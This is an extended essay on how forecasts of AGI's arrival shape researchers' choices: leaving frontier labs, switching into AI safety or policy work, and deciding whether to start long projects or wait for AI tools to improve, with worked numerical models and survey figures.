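In January 2025, some months before most of the forecasts described here, Steven Adler announced his departure from OpenAI after four years there. He had led safety work on product launches and longer-term AI systems. In a statement quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" and said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would get that far.

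Adler's fear is the one that makes deferred rewards look pointless. His account of the race comes closer to explaining why he left than the fear alone does, since a frightened safety researcher could also decide to stay and work harder. He argued that even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would face rivals that cut corners to catch up, which pushed every lab to speed up. Coxon made the same argument 20 months later and also proposed an alternative, while Adler mostly asked the labs to be candid about the regulations they needed.

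Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, left for a different reason. He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and that safety had come second to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which suggests that he had lost confidence in OpenAI but did not object to every company building AGI. The nearness of AGI made his concerns about OpenAI more urgent.

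New York magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. According to 不懂经's account, Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on the same team as Leike. Like Leike, he moved to Anthropic, in 2024, but he later left that company too. He said that OpenAI stressed the enormous benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks but needed a story in which its competitors, whether OpenAI or China, were evil. In both stories, the company ended up building more powerful AI. Wu seems to have stopped trusting that kind of reasoning altogether.

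Kokotajlo's distrust came from trying to change OpenAI from inside. He said its leaders were very good at listening carefully to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. This is evidence against the claim that one employee can affect the result, though it comes from someone who failed and left. An employee whose advice OpenAI took would have had less reason to talk to the magazine. When he resigned in 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it in order to keep shares they had already earned. He refused to sign but eventually kept his shares. He also had short timelines, but a company that ignores its staff and buys their silence would be a bad employer even if AGI were far off.

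Other reasons for leaving have little to do with when AGI arrives. One of the interviewees objected to working with the military. OpenAI staff raised similar concerns over the company's contracts with the Pentagon, and The Decoder quotes Sam Altman, its chief executive, telling them that they didn't "get to weigh in" on particular military operations. Someone who refuses to help with weapons or surveillance would do so regardless of when they expected AGI. More capable AI could still strengthen the objection, because AI lets a government analyse far more data about its citizens than human staff could.

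Another of the eight, Pamela Mishkin, had led OpenAI's economic research team and thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company. She worried that discussions of safety jumped from present-day bias to human extinction and neglected the economic shock in between. She expected a difficult transition and wanted to make it gentler. Her concern depends on AI taking over a lot of work fairly soon, but not on AGI or a catastrophe.

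Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies' safety practices. He didn't want companies to assess their own safety. An auditor has to be independent of the companies it audits however soon AGI arrives, so AGI timelines can explain when he acted but not why he needed to work outside those companies.

David Robinson's reasons are harder to classify. He published them in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had led work on its framework for handling severe risks and overseen the safety reports for twelve model releases. He objected to a culture of constant sprints, in which the company released a model, discovered the problems and then fixed them. He and his colleagues had been so busy with each release that they hardly had time to consider fundamental changes. He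 thought a frontier lab should run like a nuclear power station or a busy airport, where an occasional human error can't cause a disaster. His objection to the sprints came from experience rather than a forecast, but slow timelines would make this way of working less dangerous, since each failure would do less damage and there would be time to learn from it.

Of the cases described here, only Coxon's clearly depends on a belief that dangerous AI is one or two models away, though Adler's probably does too. For most of the others, a short timeline made a disagreement about trust, independence or the use of the technology matter more, and they might have left over it even if AI had been progressing more slowly. News reports, however, tend to present all of these people as researchers fleeing AGI.

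### When one forecast supports either choice

Two researchers who both expect AGI in 2029 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still have reason to make different choices. One might have an offer to build tests for deception that require access to unreleased models, under a manager who has delayed releases before, while the other has an offer to make training more efficient. The forecast gives the first a good reason to join, because her work would come too late if she had to wait for public access. It gives the second a reason to stay away unless he thinks the lab's lead makes everyone safer. If he already works there, he could ask to move to the safety team before deciding whether to resign.

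A researcher's views about politics matter too. If she believes that governments or rival labs might agree to slow down, campaigning for an agreement from outside could be worth more than working inside a lab. If she thinks an agreement is hopeless, she has more reason to try to improve what the leading company does. Coxon was optimistic about coordination and some of the colleagues whose plans alarmed him were not, though they could have expected AGI at the same time as he did.

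A worried employee also has to consider how long she would stay. Todd observed that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years. Someone who can tolerate two years and expects the critical decisions in 2028 should join soon. If she expects them in 2035, she would leave long before then, so she might do better to build her skills and reputation elsewhere and join around 2033. Shlegeris similarly planned to wait until the endgame to work closely with a lab. But by then a company may have little use for new staff.

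Some fear what will happen if all the worried staff leave. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that they will all leave eventually, as they ask themselves why they are there if the danger isn't falling, but it rejects the conclusion that their departure would doom everyone. One researcher's decision won't empty a lab of its safety staff, but she should still ask who would take over her work. If her replacement would approve what she refuses to approve, she has a reason to stay that a pretraining researcher with the same fears usually lacks.

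Anyone who joins to do good later can also use her forecast to limit Kokotajlo's moral debt. If she expects AGI in 2029, she should be able to name something she will have changed by the end of 2027, such as a test the company runs before each release or a rule about who can stop a training run. If by then she has only helped build a stronger model, she should consider leaving, even if the company promises that its influence will do good next year.

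## Moving into safety or policy before the window closes

Many people who have never worked at a lab believe, like the lab employees who set themselves a deadline of 2027, that people can influence how AGI turns out for only a few more years. Some therefore leave other careers for AI safety work, technical or policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers at the frontier labs to make the same move.

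### What a closing window implies

According to the "last chance" argument, people can shape the outcome only until AI systems do AI research themselves, or until companies and governments have made the most important decisions. Few people work on safety or policy today, so each newcomer adds a lot. Moving into either field now is therefore worth far more than doing so a few years later.

Suppose the window closes in January 2029 and a researcher takes six months to become useful in her new field. If she moves in January 2027, she gets 18 useful months. If she waits a year, she gets six, which is two thirds less. If the window closes in January 2037 instead, the same delay reduces her useful time by only about a tenth.

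The growth of the field gives researchers more reason to move early. If the value of a month's work halves each year as more people join, moving in 2027 is worth about 4.4 times as much as moving in 2028 when the window closes in 2029, and still twice as much when it closes in 2037. Part of the urgency therefore has little to do with the date of AGI, and anyone entering a fast-growing field might feel it. These figures also assume that a researcher who waits a year learns nothing useful in that time.

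AI systems may automate research before people have settled the main decisions about AI. Somebody will still have to choose what the systems work on and whether to trust the results, and a legislature could still pass a law. The window might close for a junior researcher in 2028 and for a senior official in 2032, so the date that matters to each person is when it closes for her kind of work.

Safety work could also become more productive shortly before AGI arrives, because researchers will know more about how AGI works and may have early versions to test. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* calls this a bad argument for moving resources away from present work. Even someone who accepts the argument has a reason to enter the field early, since she would need to be familiar with it by then.

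### A last chance to do what?

People who talk about a last chance may mean a chance to do good, to be important, or to earn money before their labour loses its value. These motives lead to different choices. Suppose a researcher applies for a safety job and a better-qualified applicant gets it. If she wanted to reduce the risk from AI, she should be mostly pleased and look for somewhere else to help. If she wanted a part in history, she has lost a chance at it. If she mainly wanted to earn while she could, she would probably have applied for a better-paid job, perhaps one that makes AI more capable.

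*Thoughts on the eve of AGI* (2025), by an early-career writer, considers several possible futures, including some in which the writer's labour would be worth nothing. But the writer strongly doubted that they could contribute much to alignment within six years, because the field didn't seem short of early-career talent. Someone in this position may have a last chance to earn money but little chance to do good through research.

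Observers confuse these motives partly because one job can satisfy all of them and sincere people can have several at once. Todd told Qureshi that he sometimes felt grateful to "play any part in this at all", and that he felt less stressed when he thought he was doing his part. He was describing how he copes with a frightening situation, though a sceptic might hear vanity in it.

A person's choice of job is stronger evidence of their motives. Todd reports that many organisations his colleagues surveyed were short of people to manage staff, do the accounts and find offices. Someone who speaks of a last chance to help but considers only prominent research posts may want to be important, though they may also lack the skills for these other jobs.

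### How 80,000 Hours changed its strategy

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 but still gave advice on many others. In April 2025, it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gave two main reasons: AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and people had a "window of opportunity" to influence it before governments and others settled laws and norms. The organisation called the change a bet that might fail, and said that not everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI.

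A reader of 80,000 Hours' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that if AGI was only five years away, experts in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work immediately, whether or not they accepted the forecast. The reader wanted the organisation to keep its broad service and launch the AI work under another name. A staff member replied that work on those risks remained in scope where it would help the world handle AI. The organisation had considered a separate website, but its existing one didn't convey how urgent it thought the problem was.

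After January 2026, 80,000 Hours lengthened its forecast from "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade". It still thought 2030 plausible, but considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its strategy, which is reasonable because its argument required only that early AGI be plausible. The revision matters more to someone who needs four years of training, because she now has a better chance of finishing in time.

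In July 2026, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would go further and stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Since late 2025, AI had improved faster than the manager expected. The manager now saw an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and thought a plateau very unlikely. Two months earlier, Todd had still included a plateau among his three scenarios.

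Critics might say that an experienced malaria specialist belongs in malaria work. The manager answered that people's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, because every field needs operations, strategy and communications. This argument applies much better to a finance director than to an epidemiologist.

The board kept its junior jobs in the same fields, mainly because those jobs teach habits useful for later AI work, such as giving accurate probabilities. This would make little sense if the manager were sure AGI would arrive in 2028. Under the policy, experienced people should move now and beginners can train elsewhere first, much as Todd recommends.

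### Switching within months

Todd told Qureshi in May 2026 that people without a background in AI could get into operations, communications or policy roles in "just a couple of months". He advises them to start with 11 essential readings and a course from BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI risk, then decide whether running organisations, communications and policy, or technical research suits them best. He then advises them to ask people at organisations they want to join how their skills might help, and what they could do in the next three months to become the best candidate. After that, he recommends applying widely, including for fellowships, and completing a project to show employers.

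In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours makes a similar appeal to lawyers, educators and financial professionals, who it thinks could have great influence if they learned about AI now. They would mostly apply expertise they already have, so a few months of study might be enough.

Programme schedules can disrupt a three-month plan. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes for outsiders, including an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Most run once or twice a year and have short application windows, and many had closed applications for the winter by October. Someone who resigns in November may therefore have to wait until the next round.

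One software engineer switched about as fast as Todd suggests. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, the engineer recalls that in 2023 they expected to need several years to build skills and connections, but they found a job in AI policy three months after leaving software. The engineer thinks others can do the same if they take the initiative and accept some trade-offs. Pranjal Garg, by contrast, had spent a few months by December 2026 applying for short research jobs in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far", as he wrote in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

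Neither case shows how often people succeed, and good figures are scarce. The *80,000 Hours* entry on Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, credits the organisation with more than 3,000 reported changes of career plan. But that total counts changed plans rather than new jobs, and it doesn't show how many people tried and gave up.

The MATS training programme has better numbers for a much more select group. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. This is encouraging for someone who gets in, but it leaves out the applicants MATS rejected. The alumni who report their progress may also be unusually successful. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that a 2025 survey with 123 responses leaned heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

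Researchers who move into safety can still end up working on capabilities. In the 2024 *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni classified their current work as AI capabilities. Two of them were doing pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom combined it with alignment work.

### An engineer and a newcomer

The argument for moving at once is strongest for people who already build and test models, such as machine learning engineers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that a strong software engineer could apply immediately for jobs contributing to experiments, even without a background in machine learning. An engineer who needs three months to become productive would have 21 months of useful work if the window closed in two years.

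A researcher risks fairly little by acting on an early date for AGI. A reader of Ord's essay for Forethought gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating its own research within five years, and argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AGI takes longer. The reader thought work aimed at long timelines was less useful if AGI came early. An engineer who learns to test models for deception in 2027 will probably still have a valuable skill in 2035.

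A newcomer who needs three years of training before he can do useful research can't contribute within the same two-year window. If he drops everything, which Kidd warns against in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, he could achieve little if AGI came early and lack the training that would have made him valuable if it came later.

But the newcomer may be wrong about the three years. The reader who told Kidd that some people contribute within their first year also thought people overestimate how long it takes to master a narrow subject, such as information security or the governance of computing power. This is more plausible for a new subject, where nobody has much of a head start, than for one that requires a lot of mathematics.

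A newcomer could test the estimate before he resigns by spending several months of evenings on a small project and seeing how he does. One of Kidd's readers applied a rule from the mathematics of search, which is to explore for about the first 37% of the available time and then commit. That allowed five or six years of exploring under a median forecast of 15 years, but it allows only about 18 months under a forecast of four. The rule is only a rough guide, because the answer depends on when exploring began. The reader found that counting a computer science degree and a software job as exploring would leave less than a year, which is still enough time for a small project.

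### Attempts that will probably fail

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* points out that it can be reasonable to attempt a switch that will probably fail. Suppose two years remain and an engineer would have to spend six months looking for a safety job, with a 20% chance of getting one. She does 1 unit of good a year through donations from her current job, and would do 10 a year in a safety job. If she stays, she does 2 units of good over the two years. If she tries, and can return to similar work if she fails, she has 1.5 years left to work after the search and can expect to do (0.2 × 1.5 × 10) + (0.8 × 1.5 × 1) = 4.2 units. Trying is the better choice, even though she has an 80% chance of failing.

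The result changes if other good applicants want the same job. If the person she beats would have done the job 90% as well, she adds only 1 unit a year by taking it. Her expected total from trying falls to 1.5, so she should stay where she is, unless that person goes on to do something equally useful. The numbers are invented, but they show why an applicant should ask how hard the post is to fill.

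What is best for the field can differ from what is best for the applicant. If five people each spend six months competing for one job, they lose two and a half years of work between them, while the employer gets a wider choice and loses very little time. A revised version, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, argues that the problem is worst for mid-career professionals, who have the most to lose by switching, and that without better data nobody can tell whether the failure rate is healthy or wasteful. Mid-career professionals are also the people 80,000 Hours most wants to move quickly. They can limit their losses by searching while still employed or by asking for unpaid leave.

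### Whether policy is too slow

Passing a law or building a government career usually takes years, so the last-chance argument is harder to apply to policy. An American who decides now to run for the House of Representatives can take office no earlier than January 2029, unless there is a special election. After Congress passes a law, officials may need months or years to write the rules that put it into effect.

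Some people who expect AGI before 2030 conclude that their plans shouldn't rely on national policy. They argue that politicians act on an unfamiliar danger only once voters care about it, and that public opinion takes many years to shift that far. When an issue becomes prominent, governments often adopt the weakest measure that will satisfy voters and powerful interests. On this view, persuading a handful of companies to take precautions is quicker.

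Others reply that governments won't ignore such a powerful technology, and that they can control it without building it. Private contractors develop many cyberwarfare tools, for example, but states fund and direct the most serious attacks. If researchers leave policy to others, governments may still act, but do it badly.

On public opinion, events have favoured the second view. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but says they don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He thinks the American government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines. But governments may still respond to a worried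 public with weak measures, as the sceptics also argue, and Congress has yet to regulate AI models at all.

Policy can also change how long the window stays open. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. If a campaign raised the chance of a ten-year delay by one percentage point, it would give everyone working on safety about five more weeks, on average. Few individual researchers could contribute as much, though raising the chance by a whole point is also beyond most campaigners. Another reader of Ord's essay thought the field did too much alignment research and too little to lengthen timelines, since alignment is less likely to succeed the sooner AGI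 comes.

Someone who expects AGI in 2029 shouldn't rule out policy, but she needs a route that is fast enough. *Policy career planning*, written around August 2026, puts the chance that AI could fully automate AI research within a year at about 10%, and considers it likely within about four years. In an ordinary policy career, it says, someone might earn two "impact points" a year for more than 30 years, so it makes sense to spend the first few getting qualified. If AI research is about to be automated, a few short periods may account for most of what she achieves, and she can't predict when they will come. The paper's example is March 2020, when the people who mattered most in the response to COVID-19 weren't always the best-credentialed epidemiologists. Some had spent years preparing plans that suddenly became important, while others were well placed and reacted fast.

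The writer expects new opportunities as often as once a month, rather than a single window that closes for good, and thinks a proposal politicians ignored in March 2026 might have succeeded in August. A newcomer who misses one opportunity can therefore prepare for the next. The writer has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a leading expert on some narrow question within 12 months, and suggests studying how they did it. These successes are weaker evidence than they appear that others could do the same, because people who spent 12 months on a question that never came up are harder to notice.

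A newcomer should pick a narrow question that officials are likely to face soon and get to know the people who would need the answer. The argument for moving before the window closes is stronger for someone who has spent ten years in government than for almost anyone else, because she can act on the next opportunity without first gaining anyone's trust. A six-year doctorate in public policy is hard to justify if AGI comes early, but it may be worthwhile if AGI comes late. As Ord told Wiblin, governments should prepare for early AI and also build institutions and treaties that may take many years, so some people need to train for that slower work.

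### Crowding, money and recruiters

The last-chance argument depends on few people working on the problem, so it weakens as more people act on it. But shortages vary widely by role. Early-career researchers may be competing for a few fellowships while organisations can't find experienced managers, so an applicant can learn little about her own prospects from the size of the field.

Much of the field's money also comes from a few funders. According to a secondhand figure from Longterm Wiki, 80,000 Hours gets 80% of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic grantmaker. If one funder supports both the organisation that advises a researcher to switch and the one that hires her, a change in its priorities could remove her job and most similar ones at the same time. A major funder's wrong belief about timelines could also spread to advisers and employers, whose agreement would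 then look like independent evidence. Before leaving a secure post, she should ask who funds the new employer and how long the money will last.

The people who recommend the switch often have an interest in recruiting. In an advertisement for its own training, MATS calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it had restarted a service that gives employers lists of promising candidates, and such an organisation succeeds when people change careers. One contributor to a discussion titled *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* admitted to probably being biased towards thinking that AI safety work does good, like others who have spent a lot of time on it or made it their career.

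Advice can be sincere even when the adviser has an interest in it. When 80,000 Hours stopped listing senior jobs in other fields, it said that it could be wrong and linked to rival job boards that still list them. However, it had fairly little to lose, because about 88% of its users already clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs.

People who stay in their jobs can be biased too. Bengio writes that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risk from AI was remote and that others would fix it in time, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. An engineer who loves her job should be as suspicious of a forecast that AGI is far off, which would let her stay, as of a recruiter's forecast that it is near. She can also ask the recruiter how many people with her background tried to switch last year and how many of them now have jobs.

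## Declining long projects that AI might soon do

Some researchers now hesitate to start projects that would take more than a few months, because AI might do the same work much faster by the time they finished. This reasoning predates modern AI and comes from thinking about space travel.

### The wait calculation

A crew that leaves for another star today might travel for thousands of years and find it already settled by people who left much later in a faster ship. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when a crew should leave if technology keeps improving, and called this the wait calculation. His example was Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, according to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). The journey would then take 145 years, and a crew that left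 earlier or later would arrive after that one.

Kennedy also described an "incentive trap", in which travellers who expect faster ships can always find a reason to stay at home. He thought it irrational to wait merely for fear that later technology would make the journey redundant, partly because growth rates can change, in which case leaving early may turn out to be better.

Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona applied the idea to computing in a December 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months and that a research group can afford only one computer. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's machine and the group waits *s* months before buying, it finishes after *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months. Waiting helps only if *N* is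 larger than the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 26 months. A group with a 41-month calculation could wait a year, buy a new computer and run it for 26 months, finishing about three months earlier than if it had started at once.

### A New Year's resolution

At the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher posted a resolution on the forum LessWrong not to begin any bigger project without a clear reason for doing it then. AI could already handle coding tasks that took machine learning researchers up to two hours, and it was improving quickly, though more slowly at generating ideas, in the researcher's experience. The post suggested assuming that the coding time for a project halves each year, so the same project would take a quarter of the engineering time if started two years later. It advised researchers to write down what they hope to achieve, and why it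 has to happen this year, before starting serious technical work.

The researcher then checked whether five papers they had worked on in 2024 had come at the right time, and three had. One showed how to steal part of a commercial language model, and researchers should generally publish a security flaw as soon as they find it. Another was a survey of open problems in AI safety that others could use as a reference. The third explained how models refuse harmful requests, and other groups soon built on it.

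The remaining two papers came too early. One was about a competition to attack and defend chatbots. Most of the work went into building the platform, and the chatbots were soon out of date. A team could have done it faster in 2026 and got more relevant results. The other was a 56-page study of how to check AI forecasters for consistency, written when good AI forecasters hardly existed. A quick 15-page version might have been enough. The researcher concluded that half the papers were mistimed, though the actual count was two out of five.

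Machine learning conferences had accepted all five papers or were likely to, so nobody would have noticed the mistake from the researcher's publication record. But the audit may undervalue the two early papers. The researcher admitted to being much better at research after a year of this work, and part of that improvement presumably came from the papers they now regretted.

The resolution doesn't depend on AGI, as its author pointed out. A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks the time coding takes will halve each year until 2029 has the same reason to postpone a project that is mostly coding. Her choice is not timeline-driven by the counterfactual test. It would be timeline-driven if she declined the project because she expected AI to do all of it within a few years, including deciding what to study.

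The post made exceptions for research that loses value with delay, removes an obstacle for other people, or teaches lasting skills. Researchers may also need to demonstrate something about current AI systems while governments or companies are still deciding what to do about them, though this is worthwhile only if the researchers can realistically reach the decision-makers.

### Why starting now usually finishes first

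Suppose a project would take four years with today's tools, and tools double in speed every year. If the researcher waited *s* years to start and then had to keep the tools she started with, she would finish after *s* + 4 × 2^(−*s*) years. She would finish soonest by waiting about 1.5 years, which would get the project done in 2.9 years instead of four.

But researchers already working on a project can switch to a new AI model on the day it comes out and keep their data and their understanding of the problem. A reader of One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an earlier essay applying the idea to AI, pointed out that this undermines the comparison with starships.

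At time *t* she works 2^*t* times as fast as she would today, so if she starts at *s*, by time *t* she has done (2^*t* − 2^*s*)/ln 2 years' worth of today's work. She finishes when this equals four, so 2^*t* = 2^*s* + 2.77. The table compares the two cases, with all figures in years.

| Wait before starting | Finish, tools frozen at the start | Labour | Finish, tools improving throughout | Labour |
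|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

If a researcher's tools improve as she works, delaying a project saves her labour but always makes her finish later. A researcher who waits two years finishes about ten months later than one who starts now, but does about 14 months less work. She has to decide whether having the result ten months earlier is worth more than whatever else she could do with those 14 months. It probably is for a flaw in software that hospitals use, but it isn't for a dataset that nobody will need until 2030.

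Waiting is also risky for her. If tools doubled in speed during the first year and then stopped improving, she would finish after 2.3 years if she started at once, but after four if she waited two years. The wait would save her only about three months of labour.

The case for delay weakens further because AI doesn't speed up every part of a project equally. Suppose two of the four years go to coding and the other two to thinking, negotiating and waiting for results, which AI doesn't shorten. Even with frozen tools, the best wait is only six months and brings the finish forward by about one month. With improving tools, the order of the work matters more than when it begins. She finishes after 3.3 years if she codes first and after 2.4 years if she codes last.

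Real projects seldom divide so neatly, because researchers often need early results to know what to think about. Still, this is the most useful version of the advice. The resolution recommended leaving many projects as written plans until AI could carry them out, and *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, another 2025 post, similarly suggested putting off projects heavy in research engineering until AI agents could follow a detailed plan. In both cases, the researcher would do the planning now.

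### Sohl-Dickstein's advice on choosing a project

In an August 2025 talk, Sohl-Dickstein warned young researchers against working extremely hard for two years on something they could have done in three days if they had waited two years to start. That would require tools to double in speed about every three months. At that rate, a researcher who kept adopting new tools would finish the two-year project in about eight months, so his warning applies mainly to people who keep working the old way. He told his audience to force themselves to use AI tools for brainstorming, coding, analysis and comments on their writing, even when the tools were awkward. He had stopped making his own plots. He also thought that directing an AI model well was surprisingly similar to supervising a graduate student, because both need a clearly defined task at the right level of detail.

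He concluded that researchers should prefer targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, which can finish before AI catches up. This discourages open-ended exploration, a result he found "horrifying" but probably true.

Sohl-Dickstein also told researchers to keep in mind "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Researchers at top universities once spent whole careers designing features for image classifiers by hand, and bigger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant. Sohl-Dickstein advised his audience to avoid problems that larger models will solve anyway and to choose work that becomes more useful as models improve. Good examples are foundational datasets, experiments that are hard to repeat, and research that sets the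 questions or standard practices for a field.

In the second half of the talk, he went through the questions he asks about his own projects, which only partly concern AGI:

- How much good would it do if it worked perfectly?
- Will it still matter on the day it is finished?
- How soon will he know whether the idea is any good, and what could he reuse if it fails?
- Why is he the right person to do it?
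- How many other people are doing the same thing?

He thought academics neglected the last question most. If colleagues immediately agree that a project is a good idea, he takes that as a sign that the project is terrible, because ten other groups are probably working on it. He thinks the best projects get him strange looks for a few minutes, even though he can explain clearly why they are important. He also said people "never go weird enough", since a few great successes count for more in a career than the typical project.

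He said that researchers should break an ambitious project into small steps, and that being unable to do so is one way to fail. This partly reconciles strange ideas with fast, targeted collaborations, which may seem incompatible. A student who follows his advice might pursue an odd idea for ten years, as long as she learns something usable every few months. She would then lose little if AI overtook her in the third year.

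Several of the areas he recommended would take a long time. He suggested using AI to model fusion reactors or large groups of neurons, studying AI models with the methods of psychology or economics, and finding out how groups of AI agents behave. He also mentioned working out how to share AI's benefits fairly, for people who can stay pragmatic in a very hostile debate.

### Early work that AI could continue

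Someone who expects AI to take over research in three years may see no point in starting on a theory that would take humans thirty. Vladimir Nesov disagreed in the 2025 post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He argued that people will be able to hand unfinished research to AI systems, and that they can direct those systems better, and rely less on the AI's judgement about what to pursue, if humans have already made the problem clearer. He had in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them). Interpretability and AI control are more likely than these to be useful soon.

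In a small example from cryptography, two groups used an OpenAI model in 2026 to prove the security of an efficient kind of unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone turning one encrypted message into two readable copies. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that for one group, the model first proposed essentially the same scheme that Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published earlier that year. The proof that the scheme was secure enough was new. Broadbent, who helped found the subject in 2019, said, "You kind of feel like you gave it on a silver platter."

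Nesov's readers disagreed about who would tell the AI to continue the work. One thought that frontier labs would decide what their AI researchers did, so anyone doing long-term theory now should worry about whether lab leaders respect it. Another replied that researchers outside the labs could give the problem to a publicly available model. A third pointed out that labs might stop selling access to their best models or keep most of their computing power for themselves. Theoretical physicist Tilloy (2026) says in the essay *The short age of dragon riders* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models are already a generation ahead of what the public can use. If that gap grows, a theorist without contacts at a lab may have to wait for someone there to take an interest in the problem.

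Another reader accepted that a half-finished theory was better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make such work about a tenth as useful. It takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems, and if the theory is wrong, AI might entrench the error. This reader suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument because it let them carry on as before, and the suspicion seems reasonable. The argument gives a theorist a reason not to regard her work as worthless, but she still has to compare it with what else she could do in the same two years.

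His argument does affect how she should do the work. If she expects an AI system to finish it, she should record her definitions, failed attempts and reasons for thinking the approach promising. A human successor could ask her about anything she left out, but an AI system might take up the problem after she has moved on. She should also work out how somebody could check the AI's results.

Some long projects can't wait, because data not collected now can't be collected later. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of research on ageing, much of which measures very slow changes. A team that starts following a group of patients in 2027 will have ten years of records in 2037. If it starts in 2032, even a superhuman analyst will have only five years of records to work with by then.

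### Skills that nobody learns by waiting

One Useful Thing describes how its writer, an academic, spent years with a team building games that teach business skills. After GPT-4 came out, a short prompt could do much of what had needed elaborate software, and the writer concluded that the team could have waited. But the writer admits that they could never have built the AI versions without first making the games by hand. The essay calls the danger of missing such lessons by waiting a "learning trap".

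Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, built an economic model of a similar worry. In each period, a researcher chooses between a short project that yields 1 immediately if it succeeds and a long project that yields more, but only in the next period. Skilled researchers always succeed, while unskilled ones succeed less often. AI improves unskilled researchers' chances, but they become skilled only by working without it. Resisting an immediate reward also has a cost, which grows with the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff available and the one the researcher takes.

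Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. Suppose also that a successful long project is worth 1.5 to her today, and that the cost of resisting temptation is the squared gap. Before AI, the short project is worth 0.40 to her. The long one is worth 0.60 minus a temptation cost of 0.16, or 0.44, so she chooses the long project and becomes skilled.

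Once AI is available, she can expect 0.80 immediately by giving it the short project. Resisting that to do the long project alone loses her 0.64, which leaves her worse off than doing nothing. If she gives the long project to AI, she gets 0.56. Doing the short project herself brings only 0.24 now, but she becomes skilled. If she values the next period at more than about 74% of the present one, she does the short project herself to gain the skill. Otherwise, she gives it to AI and never learns. Either way, she abandons the long project she would have done without AI.

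A researcher who says she is declining a long project because AI will soon do it may be right. But she may also just prefer the quicker rewards that AI now offers on other projects, in which case she is giving up the long project even though AI hasn't made it less valuable. She could test this by asking whether she would still decline it if AI were no help with the alternatives.

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, AI can also encourage learning. Skilled people face stronger temptations because they can earn more right away, so some researchers prefer to remain unskilled. AI strengthens the temptations for unskilled people too, which can remove the advantage of staying unskilled and lead these researchers to learn. But in a randomised experiment they cite, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who used AI learned less and did not work significantly faster, and those who delegated everything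 learned the least.

The model assumes that a skilled researcher does better without AI. For many technical tasks this is no longer true. Tilloy estimates that since about August 2026, publicly available AI models have been better than most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical work. He had spent weeks turning calculations into code and months optimising it, and now thinks that spending too long on such work will soon be unprofessional, "like bringing a coloring book to work". The assumption is still plausible for choosing questions and recognising dead ends, so a student who wants to keep learning has more reason to do these without AI than to solve an integral without it.

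### Leaving safety work until the end

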